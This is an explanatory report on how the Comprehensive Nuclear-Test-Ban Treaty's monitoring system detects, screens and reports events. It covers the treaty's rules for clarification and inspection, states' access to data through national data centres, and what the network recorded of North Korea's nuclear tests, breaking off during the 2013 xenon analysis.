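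Aftershocks are a good way to test cross-correlation because they are numerous and close together. After an earthquake in China in March 2008, the method proposed 71 events that were missing from the REB. An analyst reviewed 40 of them and accepted 37. Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), in *International Data Centre*, applied the method to the aftershocks of a very large earthquake off Sumatra. The REB listed about 1,200, and cross-correlation proposed 2,763 more, of which analysts checked roughly a tenth. Five of the missed events, all in the first 24 hours, had clear signals at seven stations, and one had a magnitude of 4.95. Bobrov and colleagues call such misses unacceptable for a monitoring system and warn that a nuclear tester could exploit them.

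From such cases, the paper estimated that the REB missed 50 to 70 percent of events. That percentage seems to be relative to the number of events already listed, since the paper expected cross-correlation to increase the total by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The estimate comes from aftershock sequences, where overlapping signals make ordinary processing difficult, so it may be too high for quieter times.

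The method has not replaced the ordinary pipeline. The IDC is preparing cross-correlation software for expert technical analysis, a treaty service in which it examines an event in depth on request. A search of this kind later featured in the dispute over a June 2020 event near China's Lop Nor test site.

### Ranking the air samples

Each particle station sends the IDC one gamma-ray spectrum a day, and each xenon system sends one or two. Software finds the peaks in the spectrum, matches them to isotopes and calculates concentrations. An analyst then checks for peaks that the software missed or assigned to the wrong isotope. The result places the sample on a five-level scale.

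| Level | What the particle sample contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only natural radioactivity, in normal amounts |
| 2 | Only natural radioactivity, in unusual amounts |
| 3 | Artificial isotopes relevant to the treaty, in amounts normal for that station |
| 4 | One such isotope in an unusual amount |
| 5 | Several such isotopes in unusual amounts, including at least one fission product |

"Unusual" means unusual for that station, so a concentration that is routine downwind of a reactor can be unusual on a remote island. This reduces false alarms but makes a small release from a test harder to notice where the background is already high. For xenon, the IDC uses a simpler scale with three levels: none detected, an amount typical of the station, and an amount above the station's usual range.

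When a particle sample reaches Level 5, the operator divides the filter and sends the parts to two of the network's laboratories. The laboratories can measure for longer and with more sensitive equipment, and two independent results guard against contamination or a mistake at one of them. By the end of 2025 the Secretariat had certified only five laboratories for xenon.

Reactors and isotope factories keep changing the xenon background, so the CTBTO has also been measuring it with transportable equipment. In 2025 it had systems at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka in Japan. The measurements are meant to show how the background normally varies, so that analysts can recognize an unusual release.

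To connect a sample with a possible explosion, analysts search the REB for events that fit the wind calculations and the isotopes' ages. The REB gains about 1,400 events every two weeks, so a large source region can contain many candidates. Most are earthquakes, and event screening can remove many of them.

### How event screening works

After analysts have reviewed the events, software screens them with a standard set of tests. An event is "screened out" if its measurements are consistent with a natural or non-nuclear cause and clearly unlike those of a nuclear explosion. The IDC omits it from a shorter, screened bulletin, but the event remains in the REB, and states can still examine all the data.

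Coyne and colleagues describe comparing mb with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, as the most effective test. If an event with an mb of 4.5 has an Ms of 4.2, its surface waves are far too strong for an explosion, and the software screens it out. If its Ms is only 2.7, the event stays in. It also stays in if the surface waves are too weak to measure, unless another test removes it.

The depth test removes events that are too deep to be explosions, even allowing for uncertainty in the depth. The software can also screen out an event that was clearly offshore if hydrophones with an unobstructed path to it recorded none of the strong, high-frequency sound that an underwater explosion makes. Regional tests use measurements from nearby stations, including the ratio of P to S waves.

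The screening tests can only remove events, so the events that remain are not necessarily suspected explosions. Many are small earthquakes with too few good measurements, and the IDC does not say what any of them was, because the treaty leaves that judgment to states. Screening out a real nuclear test, for instance by placing a shallow explosion deep in the Earth, would be a more serious mistake than leaving in an earthquake. NET-VISA is somewhat weaker than Global Association on earthquakes more than 300 kilometres down. If it places one too near the surface, the likely result is an extra earthquake among the events that remain, and the analyst who reviews the event can correct its depth before screening.

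## Why the International Data Centre leaves compliance to states

The treaty's Protocol, which contains its technical arrangements, leaves final judgements about events to the States Parties, the states that the treaty will bind once it is in force. Under the Protocol, the IDC's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" (CTBTO, 2022).

This is stricter than a ban on accusing states. To prove a violation, a government has to show that an explosion was nuclear and who carried it out. The IDC gives no final answer even on whether it was nuclear.

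### What the IDC must supply

Article IV obliges the Secretariat to give every State Party all the data, raw and processed, and "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". States have this right whatever their wealth or technical ability. They can also ask for the IDC's techniques, so their experts can check the methods as well as the results.

The IDC must supply event lists, bulletins and reports on how well the network is working. The screened bulletin must include a numerical score for how far each event meets the screening criteria, so a government can see whether an event failed a test narrowly or clearly.

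A state that suspects a magnitude 3 event was a nuclear test, for example, can request expert technical analysis. It can hand over recordings from its own seismometers, and the IDC's specialists must combine them with IMS data and help it to identify the source. Their work may well suggest an explosion, but the Protocol treats the result as the requesting state's product. All the other States Parties can see it and are free to disagree. The Protocol treats two other services in a similar way.

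| Service | Whose product is the result? |
|---|---|
| Standard lists and bulletins | The IDC's |
| Special study to improve the measurements of an event | The IDC's |
| Expert technical analysis to help identify an event's source | The requesting state's, but open to all States Parties |
| Screening by criteria that a state has chosen | The requesting state's |
| Analysis with software that a state has supplied | The requesting state's |

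The IDC provides all of this free of charge, within reason, so a poor state can get expert help with a suspicious event. But the state has to present the result as its own.

### Why the negotiators kept verdicts out of Vienna

Some negotiators wanted technical experts to have a larger role. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), a report for the Vienna-based Open Nuclear Network, describes their proposals, drawing on a history of the talks that the Secretariat published in 2003. Some states proposed that a scientific advisory group examine a suspected state's explanations before any decision on an inspection. Some also wanted an independent body, perhaps drawn from the Secretariat, to assess the accusing state's evidence. The treaty does not provide for the advisory group or the independent body.

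National monitoring probably explains much of why the International Data Centre leaves compliance to states. A state with its own satellites and seismic networks had little reason to let an international body overrule it. Such a state might also refuse to reveal secret evidence, so the body would have to rule without knowing everything its members knew. According to Chalmers and Wingo, some negotiators argued that evidence from national monitoring should not count in a request for an inspection. They lost, and Article IV allows states to use such evidence if they collected it in a way consistent with international law.

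Governments also worried about outside influence on the staff. The treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. It also bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the inspection team. These rules make bias less likely, but a government that expected an unfavourable verdict could still call the staff biased.

The organization has another reason to avoid accusing states: it depends on them to host its stations. If the Secretariat declared that a state had tested a weapon, it would still need that state to keep its monitoring stations running. Russian stations had outages in 2019 after an accident that was not even a nuclear test. Reporting only measurements gives governments less reason to withhold data or dismiss the Secretariat's figures as political.

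The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors report non-compliance, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, can find a state in non-compliance. The IAEA's agreements with the states it inspects forbid it to share the information it collects, so other governments must rely largely on its assessment, whereas CTBTO members can examine the evidence themselves.

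Coxhead and Jepsen, who both worked on the treaty for Australian government agencies, point out that this moves a lot of work from the international secretariat to the NDCs. They call it "both a problem and an opportunity". Each state can decide how closely to examine events, but its government needs someone able to examine them.

### Asking for an explanation

Once in force, the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) will give a state that suspects another of breaking it three formal ways to seek an explanation. It can ask the suspected state directly, and that state must answer within 48 hours. It can ask the Director-General, who heads the permanent organization's secretariat, for relevant information. Or it can put its question through the Executive Council, made up of 51 states that all the States Parties will elect from six regions.

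Under the treaty's consultation and clarification process, the Council has 24 hours to forward a question to the suspected state, which has 48 hours to reply. The Council then has another 24 hours to pass on the answer. If the answer is inadequate, the state that asked can request more clarification and eventually call for a Council meeting.

During the negotiations, India, Israel and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to make seeking clarification compulsory before an inspection. Other states feared that an inspection would then arrive too late to find short-lived evidence. Under the compromise, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clarify the matter, but they can still request an inspection at any time. In the request, a state must report what clarification it obtained or explain why it did not seek any.

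The fear of delay was reasonable. One exchange through the Council can take four days, in which time about 40 percent of the remaining xenon-133 would decay, though only about 8 percent of the argon-37. But the exchange can run alongside an inspection request, which the Council has four days to decide on anyway.

The procedures for consultation and clarification are still unfinished. The Preparatory Commission's verification committee began drafting guidelines and template letters in 2002 and shelved them a year later. Chalmers and Wingo note that nobody has publicly settled what counts as "every effort" or what information the Secretariat should provide when a state asks for its help.

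### Voting for an inspection

A request for an inspection must use IMS data, evidence from national monitoring, or both. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members have to vote for it within 96 hours, so 22 members can block it by voting against, abstaining or staying away. North America and Western Europe have ten seats and Eastern Europe has seven, so even if every member from both regions voted for the inspection, it would need 13 more votes.

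Once the Council approves an inspection, the rules favour the inspectors. They must reach the country within six days of the request and send a progress report within 25 days of the approval. The inspection then continues unless 26 Council members vote to stop it. Drilling, which can bring up samples from the explosion cavity, needs 26 votes in favour.

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* normally allows no more than 40 inspectors in the inspected country at once. According to Coxhead and Jepsen, they would begin by looking for cracked ground and signs of recent work, measuring gamma radiation, sampling gases and placing seismometers to record aftershocks. They would then examine smaller areas with ground-penetrating radar and by measuring magnetism and gravity. These methods are unsuited to searching a whole inspection area, so inspectors need a good initial estimate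 of the test's location. A test that leaked no gas and left no mark on the surface would be much harder to find.

The inspected state must give access and make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied with the treaty. It may protect military secrets unrelated to the inspection, but if it restricts access, it must try to address the inspectors' concerns in other ways. It can also refuse an observer from the accusing state, though the inspection report will record the refusal.

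The inspectors report only facts, and the Council considers whether a violation has occurred and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance, unless the treaty specifies otherwise, so finding a violation would apparently take 34 votes. A coalition could therefore have enough votes to send inspectors but too few to act on their findings.

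If the Council wants further action, it can turn to the Conference, in which every State Party has a vote. The Conference can suspend a state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures, such as sanctions. The Conference, or the Council in urgent cases, can also take the matter to the United Nations.

Very little of this machinery is available today, because the Council and the Conference will exist only after the treaty enters into force.

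| Step | Limit or vote under the treaty | Available in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the suspected state | Answer within 48 hours | Informally, with no duty to answer |
| Ask through the Executive Council | 96 hours for one exchange | No |
| Approve an inspection | 30 of 51 votes within 96 hours | No |
| Inspect the site | 60 days, plus up to 70 more | Only as an exercise |
| Find a violation | Two-thirds of the Council | No |
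| Refer the case to the United Nations | Conference, or Council if urgent | Not under the treaty, but states can go to the Security Council themselves |

States can still reduce suspicion voluntarily. The United States, for example, notifies the Secretariat before large chemical explosions in its seismic experiments, and the Secretariat can use the explosions to calibrate stations. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that nuclear-armed states could also invite one another to their former test sites. But a government that had secretly tested a weapon could decline to take part.

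### The 2026 exercise in Namibia

For now, the CTBTO practises inspections on invented cases. Its third large field exercise was scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026 in Namibia's Erongo Region. Earlier ones took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the Namibian exercise involved about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The experts set up a base in the coastal town of Swakopmund. People nominated by member states acted as inspectors.

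The teams searched about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organizers had prepared (Hartman, 2026, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*). That is close to the maximum area for a real inspection. External evaluators also took part.

The twelve years since the Jordan exercise are a long gap for an organization that needs people ready to leave within days. An exercise gives new inspectors practice and can reveal problems with equipment or transport. But Namibia had agreed to be the host, and no willing host can fully reproduce how a government with a test to hide might delay permits, restrict access or dispute each request. An exercise also cannot show whether 30 governments would vote to send inspectors.

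Coxhead and Jepsen are fairly optimistic about the Executive Council's vote on an inspection. Requests for surprise inspections under other treaties often rest mainly on one country's intelligence, which other governments may distrust. Under the CTBT, stations in several countries would probably have recorded the event, so governments would disagree only about what it was. The US National Research Council was more doubtful and thought the Executive Council might demand so much evidence that it never approved an inspection. Coxhead and Jepsen's argument is convincing for a large event that many stations recorded, but much less so for a small one near the limit of detection.

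### What the rule achieves

Almost every state has signed the CTBT, but this is only weak evidence that governments prefer a treaty organization without the power to judge compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has nearly universal membership, even though its secretariat has a greater role and must tell member states about doubts over compliance.

Equal access to data is a clearer benefit. A small country does not have to accept a great power's account of what the great power's instruments recorded, because it can obtain the IMS recordings and ask the IDC for help with them. Equal access also lets governments that disagree start from the same data.

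The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, shows how a dispute over compliance can unfold without one. In 2022 Russia used the convention's consultation procedure to accuse Ukraine and the United States of violations. It submitted 23 working papers and 184 pages of scanned documents, some of them illegible. Eighty-nine member states attended the meetings but reached no consensus. Russia then asked the UN Security Council for an investigation, and only China voted with it.

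Independent technical findings seem to help persuade states to join in questioning a suspected violator. After the secretariat of the Chemical Weapons Convention confirmed that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been exposed to a Novichok nerve agent, 45 states jointly asked Russia for an explanation. Only six joined Germany in a later request about riot control agents in Ukraine, and the secretariat had reached no conclusion in that case. Chalmers and Wingo think the finding may explain the difference. The accusations also differed in seriousness, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Russia disputed the Novichok finding, and by May 2024 neither case had produced a ruling.

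The secretariat in the Navalny case could name the poison without saying who had used it. When a radionuclide station collects fission products, the IDC can similarly report which isotopes were in the sample. The IDC has no comparable finding if the evidence is only seismic.

### Who speaks when states disagree

The rule's main weakness is that no one has the authority to settle a dispute when governments interpret the same recordings differently. Each government can cite its own experts, and countries without experts may follow their allies. Prolonged confusion could be enough to prevent a common response to a violation, even if the violator doesn't win the argument.

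The International Data Centre leaves compliance to states partly because the treaty, once in force, will provide an Executive Council through which they can judge it collectively. Chalmers and Wingo expect consultation through the Council to reach a more definite end than an open-ended exchange between two governments, even if it doesn't confirm the accusation. They seem right about the procedure, but the Council's members will be governments with alliances and trade interests, so the Council may still split along political lines.

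Clear procedures could limit abuse. If a state makes a frivolous inspection request, the treaty lets the Council make it pay for the preparations or suspend its right to request more. The treaty has no such penalties for frivolous requests for clarification. Chalmers and Wingo nevertheless advise against a detailed rulebook, which could obstruct a state with a genuine concern. They would prefer that governments discuss their expectations of the process. Such a discussion could at least settle what the Secretariat will provide, which governments would want to know before a crisis.

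Coxhead and Jepsen offer a more practical remedy, which is for NDCs to routinely examine ambiguous events together, so that experts from different countries are used to comparing results before a serious accusation arises. The CTBT doesn't require this cooperation, but states can start it before the treaty enters into force. It would be most useful if experts from rival states took part, since agreement among allies would do little to persuade their rivals.

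Public statements create another difficulty. The clause about final judgements covers the IDC's products, but journalists and governments want to hear from the head of the organization. Lassina Zerbo's 2019 statement naming the Russian stations was factual, but it also drew attention to Russia's conduct. Robert Floyd, now the Executive Secretary, faced a similar problem in February 2026 when he commented on the disputed event near Lop Nor.

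If the Executive Secretary reports that the network recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test, the accused government can present the statement as an acquittal, even though a very small test could have gone undetected. If the Executive Secretary says nothing, governments can misrepresent the data without being corrected. It is probably safest to publish the measurements with an estimate of the smallest explosion the network could have detected at that place and time.

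## Which states can use the data they receive

Leaving states to judge compliance assumes that they have people who can interpret the recordings. Tibor Tóth, a former head of the CTBTO, called the system "truly democratic" because every signatory can have the data "regardless of size or wealth or technological prowess" (quoted in Giovannini, 2021, *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*). Signatories have an equal right to the data, but their ability to use it varies greatly. In August 2025, 34 of the 187 signatories had no access, and some of the others made little use of theirs.

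### How a state gets access

A government usually begins by designating an NDC, which the CTBTO encourages but does not require. The NDC can be an existing institution. Ireland's foreign minister chose the School of Cosmic Physics at the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies in November 2009, according to the institute's *National Data Centre (NDC) for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)*. Jamaica's NDC is the Earthquake Unit at the University of the West Indies.

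The state also needs a secure signatory account with the CTBTO and a list of authorized users. Scientists can get access only if their country's diplomatic mission or official contact point nominates them on a designation form, as CTBTO's *Secure Web Portal* explains. In 2018 each state could name 28 users from six institutions, according to *Strengthening the Nuclear Test Ban in Southeast Asia* (Herzog, 2018).

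Authorized users can log in to a web portal that holds the recordings, the IDC's bulletins, figures on the network's performance, and software. They can request particular recordings from the archive or have the IDC regularly send them a selection. A country worried about one neighbour might take only the Reviewed Event Bulletin and continuous data from the five nearest stations.

All users face restrictions on how they use the data, but CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022) says they can present data at scientific meetings and in journals to the extent their results require. Researchers who get access through a contract may not pass the data to third parties or publish them in raw form.

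### What a strong national centre can do

A fully equipped NDC needs seismologists, specialists who can interpret gamma-ray spectra, and someone to run the wind models that connect an air sample to a possible source. Few countries have all of them in one place. Herzog found that some Southeast Asian centres had expertise in either waveform data or radionuclides, but not both. Rich countries specialize too. Belgium's centre concentrates on radionuclide measurements, according to *Technical and scientific activities of the Belgian Data Centre* (Gueibe, De Meutter and colleagues, 2025). A centre with only seismologists might recognize an explosion but be unable to tell whether xenon detected ten days later came from it.

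Bandwidth is a smaller problem than staffing. A centre that follows a few stations needs only a modest, reliable connection.

Regional knowledge takes much longer to acquire, and it can greatly affect what analysts learn from the same recordings. *Book Review Detect and Deter* (Hafemeister, 2012) describes threshold monitoring, in which analysts concentrate on a single site. They know from earlier events there when waves from the site should reach each station and how strong the waves should be. If the ground at a station was quiet at the expected time, they can calculate the largest event that could have gone undetected.

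The network's detection limit in the Northern Hemisphere was about magnitude 3.4, by the usual standard of detections at three or more primary stations. Using threshold monitoring and only IMS data, researchers found they could watch North Korea's test site down to a magnitude between 2.3 and 2.5, or about ten tons of explosive in hard rock. The array in South Korea was essential to this result. In an earlier study of the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, they were confident that no event above magnitude 2.5 had occurred during two months in late 1997.

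A 20-ton test in hard rock would have a magnitude of roughly 2.75. An NDC that relied on the IDC's bulletins would probably miss it, but one that had prepared threshold monitoring for the site would have a good chance of noticing that something had happened. Its analysts could not tell from this technique whether the event was an explosion, but they would know where and when to look.

The strongest national centres supply the IDC with software and data as well as receiving data from it. Norway's NDC, the seismological institute NORSAR, has given the IDC an updated interface for threshold monitoring and an archive of 20 years of data. (NORSAR also analysed the disputed event of June 2020 near Lop Nor.) The US centre has donated much of the software on which the IDC is building its new processing system, and France's centre helps to develop the IDC's infrasound software.

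Some states also have data that the IDC does not use. Hafemeister notes that the US Geological Survey received recordings from about 1,000 seismographs in near real time, and American analysts can compare these with the IMS data. But a government with no account and no NDC has to learn about a suspicious event from the news or from another government.

### How many states use their access

The number of states with access is growing slowly. The table compares the figures CTBTO (2023) gave for that year's conference on the treaty's entry into force with CTBTO's figures from two years later.

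| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States Signatories with access | 146 | 153 |
| States Signatories without access | 40 | 34 |
| Authorized users | About 1,760 | About 2,000 |
| Average users per state with access | 12 | 13 |

In 2025, 82 percent of signatories had access. If the limit of 28 users still applied, they were using less than half of their combined quota.

These totals count everyone with permission to use the data, whether or not they have ever logged in. The CTBTO acknowledged that some states with access made limited use of it, but did not say how many. It also gave no breakdown by region and no total for working NDCs. The number of states that could analyse a difficult event themselves must be below 153, probably far below.

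In January 2018 nine of the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had ratified the treaty, but only six had a national data centre. None had named its full quota of users and some had named nobody, so Herzog concluded that a few of these governments were not looking at the data at all. The figures show that a region can strongly support the treaty without having the means to check compliance, though they are almost nine years old and may have improved since.

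More than 30 African states have a national authority that deals with the CTBTO (CTBTO, 2025). Some of these authorities are still working with the organization to establish an NDC, so the number of African states with a working NDC could be much lower.

The volume of data users receive has risen much faster than the number of states with access. SeedLink, a service that streams recordings as they come in, supplied an average of 600 gigabytes a month in 2024 and 1.8 terabytes a month by the end of 2025. At the later rate, it would deliver 21.6 terabytes a year, more than the 14 terabytes the CTBTO had recently reported as its annual average for all data and products. The increase is weak evidence that new countries have begun to analyse the data, because a handful of well-equipped centres could triple the traffic by adding stations to their feeds.

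### Software, training and equipment

The CTBTO's main technical help for NDCs is a software package called "NDC in a box". The version for waveform data includes a program for infrasound, SeisComP for collecting and processing seismic recordings, and Geotool for reviewing events by hand. The version for radionuclides includes the program that the IDC's own analysts use to examine spectra. A separate program traces the winds. The European Union has helped pay for the software's development.

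A new centre can therefore start with good tools, but it needs people who know how to use them. Since 1999 the CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 NDC staff and station operators, though many of them must have since retired or changed jobs. In 2025 around 560 people took part in 24 events. Only six were training courses for NDCs, eight were for station operators, and the rest were workshops and expert meetings.

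Some of the courses are specialized. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes one in Vienna in 2024 that taught participants from twelve countries, including Ghana, Niger and Thailand, to analyse measurements of radioactive particles. The CTBTO also donates equipment that NDCs use to receive and process the data, and it installed ten such systems in 2025. Another programme paid for 16 experts from countries such as Kenya, Madagascar and Bolivia to attend meetings of the Commission's verification committee that year.

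Since 2022 the CTBTO has grouped much of this work under an initiative called National Data Centres for All (NDCs4All), which aims to enable every signatory to obtain and analyse the data. The equipment is meant particularly for the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. The European Union and Monaco have contributed money. By the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO, 13 states had created or reactivated their accounts, 17 had established or re-established a national data centre, and 19 had received equipment.

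The words "reactivated" and "re-established" show that some of these countries had an account or a centre before and let it lapse. This suggests that a donated computer and a training course are not enough unless the government keeps paying someone to do the work. The problem also affects richer countries. In 2025 the CTBTO helped two states set up an NDC, Somalia and Latvia, and Latvia is a member of the European Union.

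Between 2023 and 2025 the number of signatories without access fell by three a year. At that rate, the last of them would gain access in about 2036, though the remaining states may well be harder to bring in than the earlier ones. In 2025 the Secretariat concentrated on the regions with the lowest uptake, holding a workshop in Jamaica and translating the form for designating an NDC into French.

These figures measure what the CTBTO has delivered, not whether a new centre can locate an event or recognize an unusual xenon sample. The Secretariat has only begun to investigate that, by examining how new NDCs use the data and interviewing their staff. In 2025 it was still working out how to measure the effects of its training.

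### When a government cannot judge for itself

Suppose the network records a magnitude 3 event near a former test site, and one major power calls it a nuclear test while another calls it an earthquake. A government with a capable NDC can have its own seismologists check the event's depth and compare its P and S waves. Other governments can follow an ally or look for an answer in the IDC's bulletins.

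If most governments follow their allies, a few technically advanced states judge for the rest, which equal access was supposed to prevent. Relying on the IDC creates a different problem, because a minister without an expert adviser could easily assume that any event left after screening is a suspected test. The state could ask the IDC for expert technical analysis, but it would still need someone who knew what to request and could explain the result.

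Secret evidence makes matters worse because, as Chalmers and Wingo point out, other governments may not understand it even if its owner agrees to share it. Some of the 30 votes an accuser will need on the Executive Council would probably have to come from governments that cannot check its case. The Council might therefore accept a false accusation because enough members were loyal to the accuser, or reject a sound one because too few could tell that it was sound.

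The treaty reserves at least a third of each region's seats on the Council for states chosen based on their relevant nuclear capabilities and other criteria, which can include experience in monitoring. The Council should therefore have more expertise than the membership as a whole. But these states are also likely to include the major powers and their close allies, whose votes may depend least on the data.

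Differences in states' ability to use the data matter most for small events, because seismologists in dozens of countries would publish the location and size of a large explosion within hours.

### Sharing the work with neighbours

Building a centre like NORSAR in every country would be wasteful, and most countries arguably don't need one. Herzog recommends that Southeast Asian states share data from national stations outside the IMS, which would make monitoring more accurate and reduce the risk of misperception. A country with good seismologists could also work with a neighbour that has radionuclide experts. Giovannini credits the network with creating a scientific community from Africa to Asia, because states that host stations have a reason to train people to run them. Earthquakes and tsunamis give governments that care little about nuclear testing another reason to invest in the same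 skills.

NDCs already practise together in the NDC Preparedness Exercises, where they work on a chosen event and compare their results, and the CTBTO learns what help they need. Experts are due to discuss the first results of this year's exercise at a meeting in Montevideo from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* (2026). Participants could use data from national sources as well as the IMS. Regional workshops also took place in Vietnam, Tunisia and Peru in 2025. Mako Ronneliah Sitali, a senior geoscientist at Namibia's NDC, called one such gathering "a fantastic opportunity to learn from each other and collaborate", according to InDepthNews' *Africa's Consequential Role in Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*.

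The exercises are good evidence that centres cooperate in normal times. They are most useful to countries that have an NDC but little experience, and do not help a country that has no one to send. Cooperation could break down in a real dispute if the suspected state belonged to the region or had close allies there. Independent scientists could help, since they can analyse recordings from the many seismographs outside the IMS. But a careful study can take months, and the Council will have only four days to vote on an inspection.

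A small state can probably manage with two or three people who understand the competing analyses, know what to ask the IDC and can brief a minister within those four days. Regional cooperation can supply much of what such a team lacks, though it cannot replace the team. The IDC may also soon make the team's job easier. It already uses NORSAR's threshold-monitoring interface internally and plans to open it to outside users after converting the archive to a new format. A centre with a single seismologist could then check the smallest event the network would have detected at a particular site, without developing the method itself.

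## What the network recorded of North Korea's six tests

North Korea's six announced nuclear tests, all at its Punggye-ri site, have been the monitoring system's main real-world trial. The network recorded all six and produced its first automatic results in about one to two hours. Evidence that the explosions were nuclear was much harder to get. The 2006 and 2013 tests are the only two after which the CTBTO promptly told states that xenon readings matched the explosion, according to Kalinowski (2019), who works for the organization.

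The table draws on the CTBTO's accounts of each test. These give magnitudes rather than yields, so the yields are converted from the magnitudes using the standard formula with a slope of 0.75. The lower figure applies if the rock is like eastern Kazakhstan's, and the higher one if it is like Nevada's.

| Test | IDC magnitude (mb) | Stations that contributed | First automatic result | Reviewed bulletin (REB) | Area of location estimate | Converted yield | Radioxenon |
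|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | Under 2 hours | 2 days | 880 km² | 0.3–1.1 kt | Xenon-133 in Canada after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 90 minutes | Under 2 days | 265 km² | 1.2–4.2 kt | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | Just over 1 hour | Next day | 181 km² | 4–14 kt | Xenon-133 and xenon-131m in Japan and Russia after about eight weeks |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | About 1 hour | Next day | 214 km² | 3–12 kt | Xenon-133 in Japan after six weeks, inconclusive |
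| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | Over 100 | Soon after the raw data | Due within days | No figure given | 7–25 kt | None reported as linked |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | About 1 hour | 2 days | 109 km² | 160–540 kt | None |

### The first test, with an unfinished network

North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it intended to conduct a nuclear test, and carried it out six days later. The network was then only 60 percent operational, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. The first automatic estimate placed the test within an area of 2,389 square kilometres, more than twice the maximum of 1,000 that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. Analysts reduced the area to 880 square kilometres by adding data from auxiliary stations and correcting the automatic results.

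In 2002, the array at Wonju in South Korea recorded an earthquake less than 80 kilometres from the site of the 2006 test and of similar magnitude. CTBTO compared the recordings of the two events. The test's signal began with a large, abrupt P wave and had little S-wave energy and weaker surface waves than the earthquake's, as expected from an explosion.

The IDC issued the reviewed bulletin in two days, as the treaty will require once it is in force, but only by taking staff off other work. The CTBTO acknowledged that the result was valid only for an exceptional event, so it does not show the IDC's normal speed.

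Only ten of the 40 planned xenon systems existed, all of them experimental and none near North Korea. Wind calculations suggested that any xenon from the test would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, and peak there on 23 and 27 October. The station there measured raised levels of xenon-133 on 21 and 25 October and somewhat lower levels in between. CTBTO staff checked known sources closer to the station and concluded that a one-kiloton explosion in Korea was the most realistic explanation.

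The double peak was less useful for dating the gas release. The calculations gave the same pattern for releases up to two days after the explosion, probably because mountains in Alaska and northern Canada had shaped the plume. Stations in Japan and Alaska that collect radioactive particles found nothing relevant, even after laboratories remeasured their filters.

### What the missing xenon of 2009 meant

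Conditions for finding xenon were much better in 2009 because the test was larger and the CTBTO had 22 xenon systems, some in neighbouring countries. The CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009) predicted that gas from an immediate leak would reach stations in Japan, Russia and the Philippines between 1 and 3 June.

None of the network's stations found radionuclides that matched North Korea's May 2009 test. CTBTO staff evaluated the samples daily during three weeks of high alert. Nikkinen, Becker and colleagues (2010) describe this work in *Radionuclide data analysis in connection of DPRK event in May 2009* (DPRK is North Korea) and conclude that the network would have detected a leak of even a thousandth of the noble gas from a nuclear explosion.

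This puts an upper limit on the leak but doesn't show whether the explosion was nuclear, because the samplers would detect no radioactive gas from either a well-sealed nuclear test or a large chemical explosion. The Congressional Research Service report *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* lists several ways North Korea might have contained the gas, including lessons from the 2006 test, a larger device and good luck. It also leaves open the possibility that North Korea simulated a nuclear test with ordinary explosives.

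At a conference in Vienna that June, the seismologist Paul Richards pointed out that a bluff would have required North Korea to assemble several thousand tons of explosive and fire it all at once. According to CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event* (2009), Richards considered this technically possible but highly implausible, and thought others would have noticed the preparations. His argument is strong for an explosion of a few kilotons, but it would be much weaker for one of 50 tons, which a mining company could arrange.

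Only an on-site inspection could have settled the matter, but none could take place because the treaty was not in force. The CTBTO estimated that inspectors could detect xenon-133 in the soil above the explosion for up to 150 days. The isotope decays by a factor of about 400 million in that time, but the gas at the site starts out far more concentrated than any that reaches a station abroad.

### Xenon 55 days after the 2013 test

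North Korea conducted its third test at Punggye-ri at 02:58 UTC on 12 February 2013. The seismic waves reached the nearest stations within minutes, and 94 seismic and two infrasound stations recorded the event. States had the first automatic results in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Analysts worked around the clock and issued the reviewed bulletin by about 17:00 UTC the next day. The bulletin located the test to within about 8 kilometres, according to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013).

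The air samplers then found nothing for weeks. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea* reports that Japanese analysts checked three weeks of data from stations in Japan and around North Korea without finding significant evidence of a test. On 12 March the CTBTO said it had detected no xenon attributable to the test. Tokyo Weekender later reported that by mid-March the CTBTO considered a detection highly unlikely.

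The pessimism was reasonable because xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.25 days. In 55 days it goes through 55 / 5.25 = 10.5 half-lives, and the fraction left is

(1/2)^10.5 ≈ 1/1,400.

If the same amount of gas had escaped immediately and reached a station in the same winds three days after the test, the reading would have been nearly 1,000 times as strong. The two shortest-lived isotopes, xenon-133m and xenon-135, had decayed almost completely. Xenon-133m had gone through 25 half-lives, leaving about one part in 34 million, and xenon-135 had gone through 144 half-lives. The longer-lived xenon-131m falls only to about 1/25 of its original amount in the same time.

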